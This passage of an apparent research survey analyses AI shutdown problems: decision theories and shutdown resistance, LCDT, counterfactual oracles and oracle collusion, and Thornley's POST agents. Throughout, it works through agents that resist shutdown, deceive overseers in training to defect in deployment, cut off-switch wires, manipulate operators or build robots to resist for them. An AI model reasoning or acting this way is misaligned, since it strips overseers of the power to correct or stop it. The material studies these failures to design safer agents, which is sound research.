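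Even with a discount factor of zero, EDT and FDT can disagree about whether to resist shutdown. Suppose running is worth 1 per step, and resisting lowers the present step's reward by 0.2 but raises the chance of running at the next step from 0.7 to 1. An EDT agent already knows that it is running, so evidence that its predecessor resisted adds nothing to the value of resisting. Resisting is worth 0.8 and allowing shutdown is worth 1, so it allows shutdown. An FDT agent multiplies the reward from each policy by the chance that the policy would have left it running at this step. Resisting is then worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and allowing shutdown is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so it resists.

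A CDT agent can also act in ways that benefit future agents if it doesn't know which step it is in. In another version of the problem, pushing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. If the agent assigns probability q to being past that step, pushing is worth 1 − 10q, and the agent refrains once q exceeds 0.1. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment may behave well in both because the benefit of being deployed might be large.

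Uncertainty about identity can make selfish players cooperate. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Alice and Bob each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that their actions will be swapped, each expects 0.5 when their choices differ. Each player then does better by cooperating, expecting 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates and 0.5 instead of −1 if the other defects.

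### Training that rewards foresight

A designer can set the discount factor to zero and still get an agent that invests in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
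| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent with a discount factor of zero should learn to defect, and agents trained by a standard method almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

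Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes. First, selection among learners can favour results over more than one step. Second, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward. To test the second explanation, they removed the selection among learners and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward that goes with each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

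The second cause is that the agent may learn in a way that resembles EDT. A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards it received when it took that action, which amounts to conditioning on the action. If the agent usually repeats its last move, this makes cooperating look better than it is. A designer who intends to build a myopic CDT agent may therefore get one that behaves partly like an EDT agent.

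Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it were absent. A discount factor of zero hides the incentive to influence the future, but changing the training method can reveal it. Training could reveal an incentive to avoid shutdown in the same way if it selected agents by how much they achieved over a long run, since agents that avoided shutdown would tend to achieve more.

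As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to arrive. Cooperation mostly fell back to near its original level, though it remained as high as 20% in some small populations with frequent selection. The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Only learners above 60% accuracy caused more change than ordinary ones, so a test on weak learners might miss the problem.

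*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. Training an agent on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that it will reason only about them, and an agent that does may still have the wrong goal, such as never pushing the button.

### Cutting the links to other agents

*Open Problems with Myopia* therefore looks for a decision theory that is deliberately "dumb". An agent with this theory would always defect against its copies, break any deal that rested only on the parties reasoning alike, never doubt which agent it was, and never rewrite itself to follow a different theory. CDT meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because a CDT agent can gain by rewriting itself, as the agent with the tested copy could.

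Shimi and Hubinger's lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) changes the causal graph that a CDT agent uses. The agent cuts the last link of every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then chooses the act with the best consequences in the altered graph.

The agent still needs some prediction of the decisions it has cut off, so it uses a fixed prior over its own act. If D is another agent's decision and a′ stands for each act the LCDT agent might take, the two theories predict D as follows:

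- CDT: P(D | do(a))
- LCDT: Σ prior(a′) × P(D | do(a′))

The second expression doesn't depend on the act a that the agent is considering, so the agent plans as if its choice couldn't affect D. It can still learn from experience how it affects people, because it makes the cuts only when choosing an act.

Shimi and Hubinger test the theory on two problems that reward deception. In the first, iterated imitation, an agent gains utility by matching a human's action in each round. It knows what the human will do in every round but the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent's action differed from the human's in every earlier round, and acts at random otherwise.

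Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five rounds, and that a match is worth 1 in each of the first four and 10 in the last. An agent that matches whenever it can expects 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, while an agent that deliberately gets the first four rounds wrong is sure of 10. CDT and EDT agents therefore both get them wrong. An LCDT agent cuts the links from its early actions to the human's last decision, so it counts each wrong answer only as a loss of 1 and matches whenever it can.

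In the second problem, an agent passes through training steps, where an overseer watches it, and then deployment steps, where nobody does. It can't tell the steps apart and doesn't remember earlier ones. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the overseer stops it. If it defects in deployment, it gets 4. If it cooperates, it moves to the next step, or gets 0 if it is at the last one.

With one step of each kind, always defecting is worth 1 and always cooperating is worth 0. If the agent cooperates with probability x, it expects (1 − x) + 4x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 3/8. The best plan is thus to defect with probability 5/8, for an expected utility of about 1.56. (Shimi and Hubinger mention a probability of 1/3, which fits the payoffs of the older puzzle on which they based theirs.)

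A CDT agent won't settle on always defecting. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that a CDT agent assumes it can change its present action without changing its behaviour at other, indistinguishable steps. If it always defected, it could only be at the training step. It would reason that cooperating once would take it to deployment, where it would defect and get 4 instead of 1.

An LCDT agent assumes that its actions cannot influence the overseer, so it expects nothing it does in training to make a difference. Defecting in deployment is worth 4, so the agent defects at every step, and the overseer catches it at the first one.

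Shimi and Hubinger want this result, though it may look bad. They expect an LCDT agent with bad goals to misbehave in training, where designers can see and correct it. They don't expect LCDT to give an agent good goals.

LCDT also removes the agent's reason to rewrite itself, because the agent plans as if it couldn't influence its own later choices or those of its copies.

### What LCDT does about an off switch

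In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman uses causal influence diagrams to explain LCDT as counterfactual planning, in which the agent plans for a world with some causal links missing. Without those links, the agent has no instrumental control incentives over other agents' decisions. LCDT removes these incentives for everything that people and other agents decide, whereas causal indifference removes them only for the press of the off switch.

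Suppose the parcel machine's operators have a button connected by a wire to its power supply. Two paths lead from the machine's act to the parcels:

- act → press → shutdown → parcels
- act → wire → shutdown → parcels

The press is a human decision, so LCDT cuts the arrow leading into it. The path through the wire contains no other agent, and LCDT leaves it alone. Sending the operators a persuasive message again takes as long as sorting 5 parcels and lowers the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.05. Cutting the wire takes as long as sorting 50 parcels and makes shutdown impossible. If the machine's prior is that it will leave the switch alone, the expected numbers of parcels are:

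| Act | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 |
| Send the message | 0.95 × 995 = 945.25 | 0.8 × 995 = 796 |
| Cut the wire | 950 | 950 |

Under LCDT, the machine has no reason to manipulate the operators, but it still cuts the wire. It would have no reason to hide this, because hiding it would help only by affecting what the operators decided.

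The prior matters here because the machine and the operators can both affect the shutdown. If the machine's prior gave probability 1 to sending the message, it would put the chance of a press at 0.05 whatever it did. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 950, as much as cutting the wire.

LCDT also gives the machine no reason to comply with a request to shut down. Designers could add a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 800 + 0.2c, so the machine would stop cutting the wire once c exceeded 750. A high reward made the ordinary machine throw parcels at its operators, but an LCDT machine values doing so at 760 + 0.2c, always 40 less than leaving the switch alone. If it could press its own button without losing any time, however, it would do so once c exceeded 1,000. Designers would still have to protect the wire and the button, but they would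 no longer have to balance the reward against every way of influencing people.

This depends on labelling the press as somebody's decision. Carey and Everitt model the human's response in their shutdown diagram as an ordinary variable rather than a decision, because they analyse only the agent's choices. If the machine planned with that diagram, it would keep the arrow from its act to the press, so it would send the message whenever it couldn't reach the wire.

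### Objections and replies

LCDT needs every agent in its model to be labelled as one. Shimi and Hubinger accept that an LCDT agent would be willing to deceive a human it modelled as a collection of mechanical parts. Holtman adds that a single node in a machine-learned model might represent vases, conveyor belts and people. Shimi and Hubinger hope that large language models already have a concept of an agent, since so much human writing depends on it. They also suggest training the system to copy how people ascribe intentions, because people tend to see too many agents rather than too few. Holtman thinks that even imperfect labels would prevent some kinds of manipulation.

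Correct labels of agents would not prevent every kind of manipulation. One commenter imagined an LCDT agent swapping the wiring of buttons A and B just before someone chooses between them, which changes what her decision does but not the decision itself. Shimi replied that the agent would do this openly, so overseers could notice it in training. The commenter agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the change, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either.

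LCDT makes an agent much less useful around people. The agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it plans as if the request would have no effect. If its reward comes directly from a human's judgement, it is indifferent between all its options. Holtman expects the agent to do better when a sensor provides the reward, and considers this a promising use of LCDT because the agent would have little incentive to manipulate bystanders.

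The agent also has trouble with plans of several steps, because it treats its own later decisions as beyond its influence. A commenter considered two priors it could have about those decisions. If it expects to do nothing after the present moment, it can't think things through, because it won't start a long plan or even gather information before deciding. If it expects to go on choosing much as it does now, it is planning for the long term again, and may build a paperclip factory, confident that its later self will run it. Shimi agreed with this analysis and said he didn't know where the prior should come from.

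Shimi and Hubinger considered a looser version in which the agent keeps its links until they have passed through a set number of decisions. Allowing even one decision was enough to make the agent deceive the human in iterated imitation.

Joe Collman raised a more basic objection, using the example of someone flying a kite. When an LCDT agent considers burning the kite, it has to predict the flyer's next move as if it wouldn't burn it. It may conclude that the kite is almost certainly gone and that she is probably still flying it. Holtman replied that a causal model will always compute a score for this case, as if she were miming with an invisible kite, but agreed that the score may be worthless. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent chooses an action and doesn't affect what it learns.

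Collman worried that such an agent would ignore enormous harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later decisions will be the same whatever it does now. Hubinger answered that the agent would also do this in training, where designers could correct it. That works only if training includes the situations in which the harm would occur, and if the agent's behavior in training does no lasting damage.

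Hubinger's preferred use for LCDT avoids most of these problems by having the agent only predict and output what an idealised adviser would say. The adviser, called HCH, is a human who can consult simulated copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent's utility depends only on how closely its output matches HCH's, so it doesn't need to influence anyone. It also has no reason to make HCH easier to predict, which a CDT agent might do.

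Collman replied that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that count as agents. The LCDT agent would then plan as if it couldn't affect those parts, and would misjudge any change it made to the simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. Holtman also warned that small errors in the model of the human could grow as simulated copies consulted one another. Holtman rated LCDT as no better at suppressing deception than a time limit or very steep discounting.

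## Rewarding only answers that nobody reads: counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through the people who read its answers, so restricting an agent to answering doesn't remove its reasons to manipulate people or avoid shutdown. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, which would then collect the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximised its reward would give such an answer to every question. Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

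### How the reward works

Usually the oracle writes its answer and shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. But with a small probability there is an erasure event, E, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R′ = I_E × R

where R is the accuracy score, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

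Suppose some answer would persuade its readers never to switch the oracle off. It can persuade them only if they read it, and then I_E and the reward are both 0. So the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, or by staying on after they read the answer. During an erasure, it would lose its reward if somebody cut the power to the scoring system, but it can't influence that person through an answer nobody reads. This assumes that the oracle can act only through its answers and can't tamper with the scoring.

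R must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle's expected score is highest when it reports its true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o is the answer. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle's best answer is E[F | E], the expected outcome given the erasure. Utility indifference similarly conditions on the button not being pressed. But a random erasure is not evidence about anything else, so intervening to hide the answer would give the same figure. The causal counterfactual for buttons relies on rare events in the same way.

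Suppose people ask an oracle to forecast a share's price next month. If they read no forecast, the price has a mean of 60 and a variance of 25. They trust the oracle so much that any forecast above 90 comes true because they read it, while lower forecasts have no effect on the price. The table compares an ordinary oracle, whose answers people always read, with a counterfactual oracle, whose answers have a 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads them.

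| Answer | Ordinary oracle's expected loss | Counterfactual oracle's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 |
| 80 | 25 + 20² = 425 | 0.01 × 425 = 4.25 |
| 95 | 0 | 0.01 × (25 + 35²) = 12.5 |

The ordinary oracle gives an answer above 90, and the counterfactual oracle answers 60. Every answer above 90 gives the ordinary oracle a loss of 0, so the scoring rule doesn't determine which of these answers it gives, although its answer sets the price.

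Another proper rule, 2Fo − o², differs from the squared-error rule only by adding F². If the answer can't affect F, the two rules reward the same answers. If it can, the ordinary oracle under the second rule scores 9,025 for making the price 95 and 1,000,000 for making it 1,000, so it has a reason to push the price as high as possible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper rules can reward manipulation when they do. Chan also constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids the problem in a model with audits.

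Even a prediction chosen without any intelligence can fulfil itself. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game like Newcomb's problem, with feedback after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because the participants changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

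### Twin diagrams and blank screens

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent the design with a twin diagram, which contains two copies of the world. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects what happens. In the other copy, nobody reads it. The paths are:

- answer → actual outcome
- answer → reward
- outcome if nobody reads → reward

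A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the actual outcome, because no path in its diagram runs from the answer through the actual outcome to the reward. An ordinary oracle does have this incentive, since the actual outcome affects its reward.

Everitt and colleagues also think that a system trained on past data, which its answers could not have affected, will keep acting as if its answers have no effect once people use it. Rubi and Johannes are less sure in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, because past data are equally consistent with a system that ignores the effects of its answers and one that would take those effects into account if there were any. Random erasures can distinguish the two systems. In the share example, a system that answered 95 because people would probably read its answer would have a large loss whenever that answer was hidden.

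In machine-learning terms, an erasure turns the current question into a training example. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes this procedure, in which designers choose the training examples at random after the system has answered. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave well only on the training examples. But with a 1% chance of erasure, the system gets only about one training example per 100 questions, and it can't learn from that example until its outcome is known.

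Holtman hides the answers only in the oracle's planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best predict events in that world, then displays it in the real one. In the share example it would answer 60, and nobody would have to throw away an answer. But the oracle has to learn how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests using earlier periods when people had answers only to unrelated questions, since those answers would have told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would.

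### What the oracle must not influence

The counterfactual oracle's reward depends on whether an erasure occurs, so it may have a reason to cause or prevent one. Suppose the reward for a hidden answer about the share is 100 − (F − o)². An answer of 60 then earns 75 on average if it is hidden and 0 if people read it, so the oracle would prefer its answers to be hidden.

Suppose the operators find any forecast below 55 suspicious and withhold it half the time, and the scoring system treats this as an erasure. An answer of 60 scores 0.01 × 75 = 0.75 on average, but an answer of 54 scores 0.5 × (75 − 36) = 19.5, so the oracle answers 54. Removing the 100 points would reverse the incentive. A hidden answer of 60 would then score −25 on average, so the oracle would prefer people to read everything it wrote. Adjusting the reward to make the oracle indifferent would require knowing how hard each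 question was. It is simpler to decide erasures by a random draw that the answer cannot affect. Holtman's version avoids this problem because it has no real erasures to cause or prevent.

Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer protects people only if the oracle also gives no weight to later questions. In the last example, an answer that is wrong by 10 lowers the expected reward by 0.01 × 100 = 1. If that answer pleased its readers so much that they asked 100 more questions, those questions would add about 75 to the expected reward. An oracle that added up rewards across questions would therefore flatter its readers to stay in use. Rubi and Johannes think training will probably produce an oracle that considers each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

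The scoring system needs protection too. A discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* compares an oracle that tries to be accurate with one that tries to make the scoring system report a low loss. The two behave alike in training unless they get a chance to tamper with the scores. A simple calculation in a sealed system is probably harder to tamper with than a human judge, though tampering is still possible. The oracle might also give answers that suit a hostile agent because it expects that agent to gain control of the training signal later.

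### Forecasts for a world that never got them

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed baseline profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. As the design implies, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

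A useful warning tells people what would happen without it. Suppose a boiler has a 90% chance of exploding, and engineers will repair it if the oracle puts the chance above 70%. The repair would reduce the chance to 1%. An ordinary oracle scored on squared error does best by answering 70%, the highest figure that doesn't lead to a repair. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13, compared with at least 0.48 for any higher answer. The engineers do nothing, and the boiler probably explodes. A counterfactual oracle answers 90%, so the engineers repair the boiler.

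The design fails when people want an answer that works only if someone reads and follows it. If the engineers ask for a repair plan and score it by whether the boiler survives, every plan gets the same score, because nobody follows a hidden plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests it after an erasure. A machine could carry out hidden repair plans automatically, but then the oracle would be controlling a machine, which is what the design was meant to avoid.

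A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who does read it knows this premise is false. His example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will see the answer, so 10% and 90% would both be self-fulfilling. A counterfactual oracle avoids choosing between them by estimating her chances if nobody read the answer, but she and her investors will read it.

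Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, chosen by a fixed rule that leaves the oracle no discretion. The actual outcome must fall inside the range however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome without any forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by repeatedly asking for a corrected one. For the company with a baseline of 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5. This seems a good answer when the range is narrow, but the founder may learn little from a wide one.

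In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a system that predicts what would happen if people received a given answer, treating the answer as an intervention. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If several answers would each come true if given, separate code that people can audit picks one by explicit rules. An earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), was closer to the counterfactual oracle. The system would make predictions as if its answer had been deleted, and a second copy of it would check whether revealing the answer might do harm.

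### When people read another oracle's answer

Hiding one answer doesn't help much if people read another answer to the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expects people to read the second one's forecast of 95, it expects a share price of 95 and gives that answer too. The designers wanted E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected price if both answers are hidden, but rewarded the first oracle for E[F | E₁]. Rubi and Johannes add that operators who want an answer will probably ask again in different words, which has the same effect.

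The problem can arise without any mistake by the operators. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people can read the other's. In the company-profit example, with a separate 1% chance of erasure for each oracle, they agree when

o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6

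which gives about 10.4. This is almost the self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5, and far from the 6 that each oracle was designed to give. Neither oracle has to care about the other or reason about copies for this to happen.

An oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world might build another one and ask it the same question. Ruling out all oracles would prevent this, but the predicted world would then be very unlike ours. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to make such predictions, since no question ever gets resolved in such a world. Rubi and Johannes also consider having the oracle predict a world in which a simple program that always gives the same probabilities replaces it.

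### Oracles that coordinate

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to help other oracles under CDT, but it may have one under EDT or FDT. In the share price example, two departments could ask two runs of the same oracle the same question, and each answer would have a separate 1% chance of being erased.

A CDT run that expects the other to answer 60 also answers 60. The two can't settle on an answer just above 90. If one expects the other to answer 90.1, its best answer is 0.99 × 90.1 + 0.01 × 60 = 89.8, because there is a small chance that both answers are hidden. But an answer of 89.8 doesn't make itself true, so the other run does best to answer 60. The two can't settle on a higher answer either, because the best reply to it is always slightly lower.

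An FDT run supposes that both answers change together. If both runs answer 60, each run's expected loss when its own answer is hidden is 25. If both answer 90.1, people will almost certainly read the other run's answer and make it true, so the expected loss is only 0.01 × (25 + 30.1²) ≈ 9.3. The FDT runs therefore answer 90.1 and move the market. An EDT run also answers 90.1 if it is more than about 98% sure that the other run will match it and expects the other run to answer 60 otherwise.

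Each run can help the other at almost no loss to itself, because it isn't scored when people read its answer. The same reasoning could lead a run to send much worse messages, such as instructions for building a program that would make the other run's prediction come true. Rubi and Johannes warn that considering each question separately doesn't prevent this kind of cooperation. The twin diagram doesn't show the problem, because it doesn't link the decisions of different runs.

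Making the designers' own oracle use CDT may not be enough. Suppose another company's oracle uses FDT, and the CDT oracle can work out that the FDT oracle will answer 95 whatever happens. The CDT oracle's best answer is then 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 60 = 94.65, which is also self-fulfilling when people read it. The FDT oracle's expected loss falls from 25 to about 12.6, so it has a reason to stick to 95.

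Designers who control every run can use one random draw to hide all the answers to a question together. An oracle then gets a reward only when people read none of them, and the best answer is 60 under CDT, EDT and FDT. Readers discussing the problem behind the semiconductor example proposed something similar for oracles that no single group controls, in which each oracle would predict a world where no oracle's answer can ever be read. A shared draw is easier to build, but other companies would have to agree to it, and it can't hide an answer that people read last week and are still acting on. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to a single predictor and leave the question of how several would interact to future work.

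## Changing the form of the agent's preferences

The designs so far change what an agent counts, what it supposes about the button press, or what it believes about people. Almost all of them leave the agent able to rank any two outcomes, such as a short run that achieves one thing and a long run that achieves another. Elliott Thornley, whose shutdown button model was discussed earlier, wants designers to remove this ability. An agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs would have nothing to gain by extending its own.

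### Three theorems about agents that can rank everything

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Such an agent chooses among prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. A history is everything that happens, and everything the agent does, until it shuts down. The first theorem has six conditions:

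- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: it predicts what it would do at the next step and values its present acts accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
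- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Better chances: it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

If an agent meets all six and prefers its prospects without a press to its prospects with one, it will always try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will always try to cause one. In the earlier example, the chance of a press was 0.3 if the agent left the button alone and 0.1 if it tried to prevent a press. Trying therefore raises the chance of no press from 0.7 to 0.9, so an agent that meets "better chances" and prefers its prospects without a press will try. The theorem doesn't assume a utility function, so it covers more agents than the earlier theorems of Soares and colleagues.

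The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds one condition:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Under these conditions, if an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, improving either one makes the agent prefer it. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about whether its off switch is pressed.

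One might hope that the effort of interfering with the button would deter the agent. The third theorem addresses this. It keeps the three conditions of the second and adds two more:

- Pareto indifference: the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Minimal patience: in at least one case, it would give up some utility now for enough later, and would turn down a gain now that lost it too much later.

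Suppose the agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 5 tomorrow to finding 5 today and 3 tomorrow, which it prefers to finding 6 today and 1 tomorrow. If it also prefers 5 and 3 to finding 5 today and then shutting down, it must prefer 4 and 5 to that shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to prevent the off switch from being pressed tomorrow. If it instead prefers the shutdown to 5 and 3, it must prefer the shutdown to 6 and 1, so it would give up a fact today to cause the press. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

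An agent that leaves its button alone must violate at least one condition or have no preference about the press. Several remedies can be sorted by the condition they drop:

| Remedy | Condition dropped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that can't think one step ahead | Backward induction | It is of little use |
| An agent that counts only the present step | Minimal patience | Most useful work needs planning |
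| Utility indifference | Option set independence | The agent manages the news and neglects its subagents |
| A trained aversion to interfering with the button | Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The aversion must be strong and cover every kind of interference |
| No preference between short and long runs | Completeness | The agent ignores some effects that people care about |

Shutdown-seeking agents can meet every condition because they prefer to have their off switch pressed. The off-switch game also keeps the conditions unchanged. Its robot takes a press as evidence that its plan is bad, so the robot no longer prefers to continue.

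### From incomparable lengths to a rule of choice

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (histories). A POST agent prefers some histories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two histories of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so the agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

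People can have similar preferences about everyday things. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number can't represent these preferences. A POST agent never prefers a long history to a short one, however much the long one is improved.

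Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside training a competent agent never chooses between runs of known length. Every act leaves some chance of every length, even if early shutdown is 1% likely when the agent resists and 99% likely when it doesn't. A competent agent would not give any length a probability of zero, because it could never revise that by conditioning on new evidence. The agent is therefore always choosing between prospects that include the same possible lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

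To derive a POST agent's choices, we also need the principle that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer who doesn't care which flavour a wheel selects won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias it. For a POST agent, this principle gives a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent always chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good given every possible length and better given some length.

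His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but raises the chance of a second step from 0.1 to 0.9.

| | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for the short run and the long run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 in the short run and 3 rather than 2 in the long run, so it allows shutdown even though nobody has given it a good goal.

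Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better given a short run and the second is better given a long one. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. If l is a possible length and X an option, the two rules rank options by:

- Expected utility: Σ P(l | X) × u(X | l)
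- Neutrality+: Σ u(X | l)

The agent now compares 1 + 1 = 2 with 0 + 3 = 3 and invests. Designers can make it act as if some run lengths were more likely than others by rescaling the utilities, for instance by counting a dollar in a short run half as much. But these weights stay fixed whatever the agent does, so it behaves as if it couldn't affect how long it runs, even though it may know that it can.

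The rule resembles Taylor's three-sided die, but it puts fixed weights on lengths instead of on whether the button is pressed. Like Taylor's agent, and unlike one with utility indifference, a neutral agent still considers early shutdown when it plans. Taylor's method sets the button press by intervention, while Thornley's conditions on the length.

### Where conditioning on length goes wrong

Neutrality makes the choice between CDT, EDT and FDT less important. In the example of the tested copy, the theories differed on how disabling the switch was linked to survival, but a neutral agent ignores its chance of survival. If the effort of disabling the switch lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent gets 9 instead of 10 if it survives and −1 instead of 0 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone under all three theories. The ten copies that could save themselves by resisting together would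 also comply, since each would lose 1 by resisting and gain only a longer run, which a neutral agent gives no weight.

The agent can still resist shutdown when an act and a length together are evidence of something else. Suppose that resisting and surviving would show that the paperclip agent was powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Under Neutrality+, resisting is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley points out that this can happen even if the agent follows CDT, because the evidence comes from conditioning on the length, not on the act.

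He expects such resistance to be feeble. Surviving after a token effort would be even better evidence of power. If surviving that way meant 11 paperclips, the agent would make the effort even if this raised its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects surviving after *allowing* shutdown to be good news, because it suggests that people approve of the agent. The example of the tested copy supports this. If a CDT agent starts with an even chance of having a flag, it becomes 80% sure that it is unflagged if it survives with its switch left alone, but only 67% sure if it survives with the switch disabled.

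Conditioning also lets the agent manage the news. Suppose it will earn its user $2 for certain, and a coin then decides whether it can earn a further $3 (tails) or nothing more (heads). After tails, there is an 80% chance that its operators shut it down before it earns the $3. The agent could first build a robot that resists on its behalf after tails and lowers this chance to 20%. A short run yields $2 either way. Given a long run, the expected total is

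- Without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50
- With the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 ≈ $3.33

The agent builds the robot because more of its long runs then follow tails. It would also build it under CDT, for the same reason that an agent with utility indifference built the arm.

Thornley replies that the agent has to act before the toss, because a neutral agent won't give up earnings to resist once the coin has landed. With these numbers, it builds the robot only if doing so lowers its earnings by less than about 42 cents. It also has no reason to hide the robot. If it could save 50 cents by building the robot openly, it would, even if this raised the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. So the danger is greatest where an agent loses little by binding itself and the act happens to be inconspicuous, as might be the case for a program that can start another program with one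 line of code.

The same indifference to survival makes neutral agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working yields $100 on average and stealing only $3. A neutral agent steals anyway, because it compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, and stealing earns a dollar more in each case. When it considers the longer run, it counts the later $100 in full, even though stealing leaves only a 1% chance of earning it.

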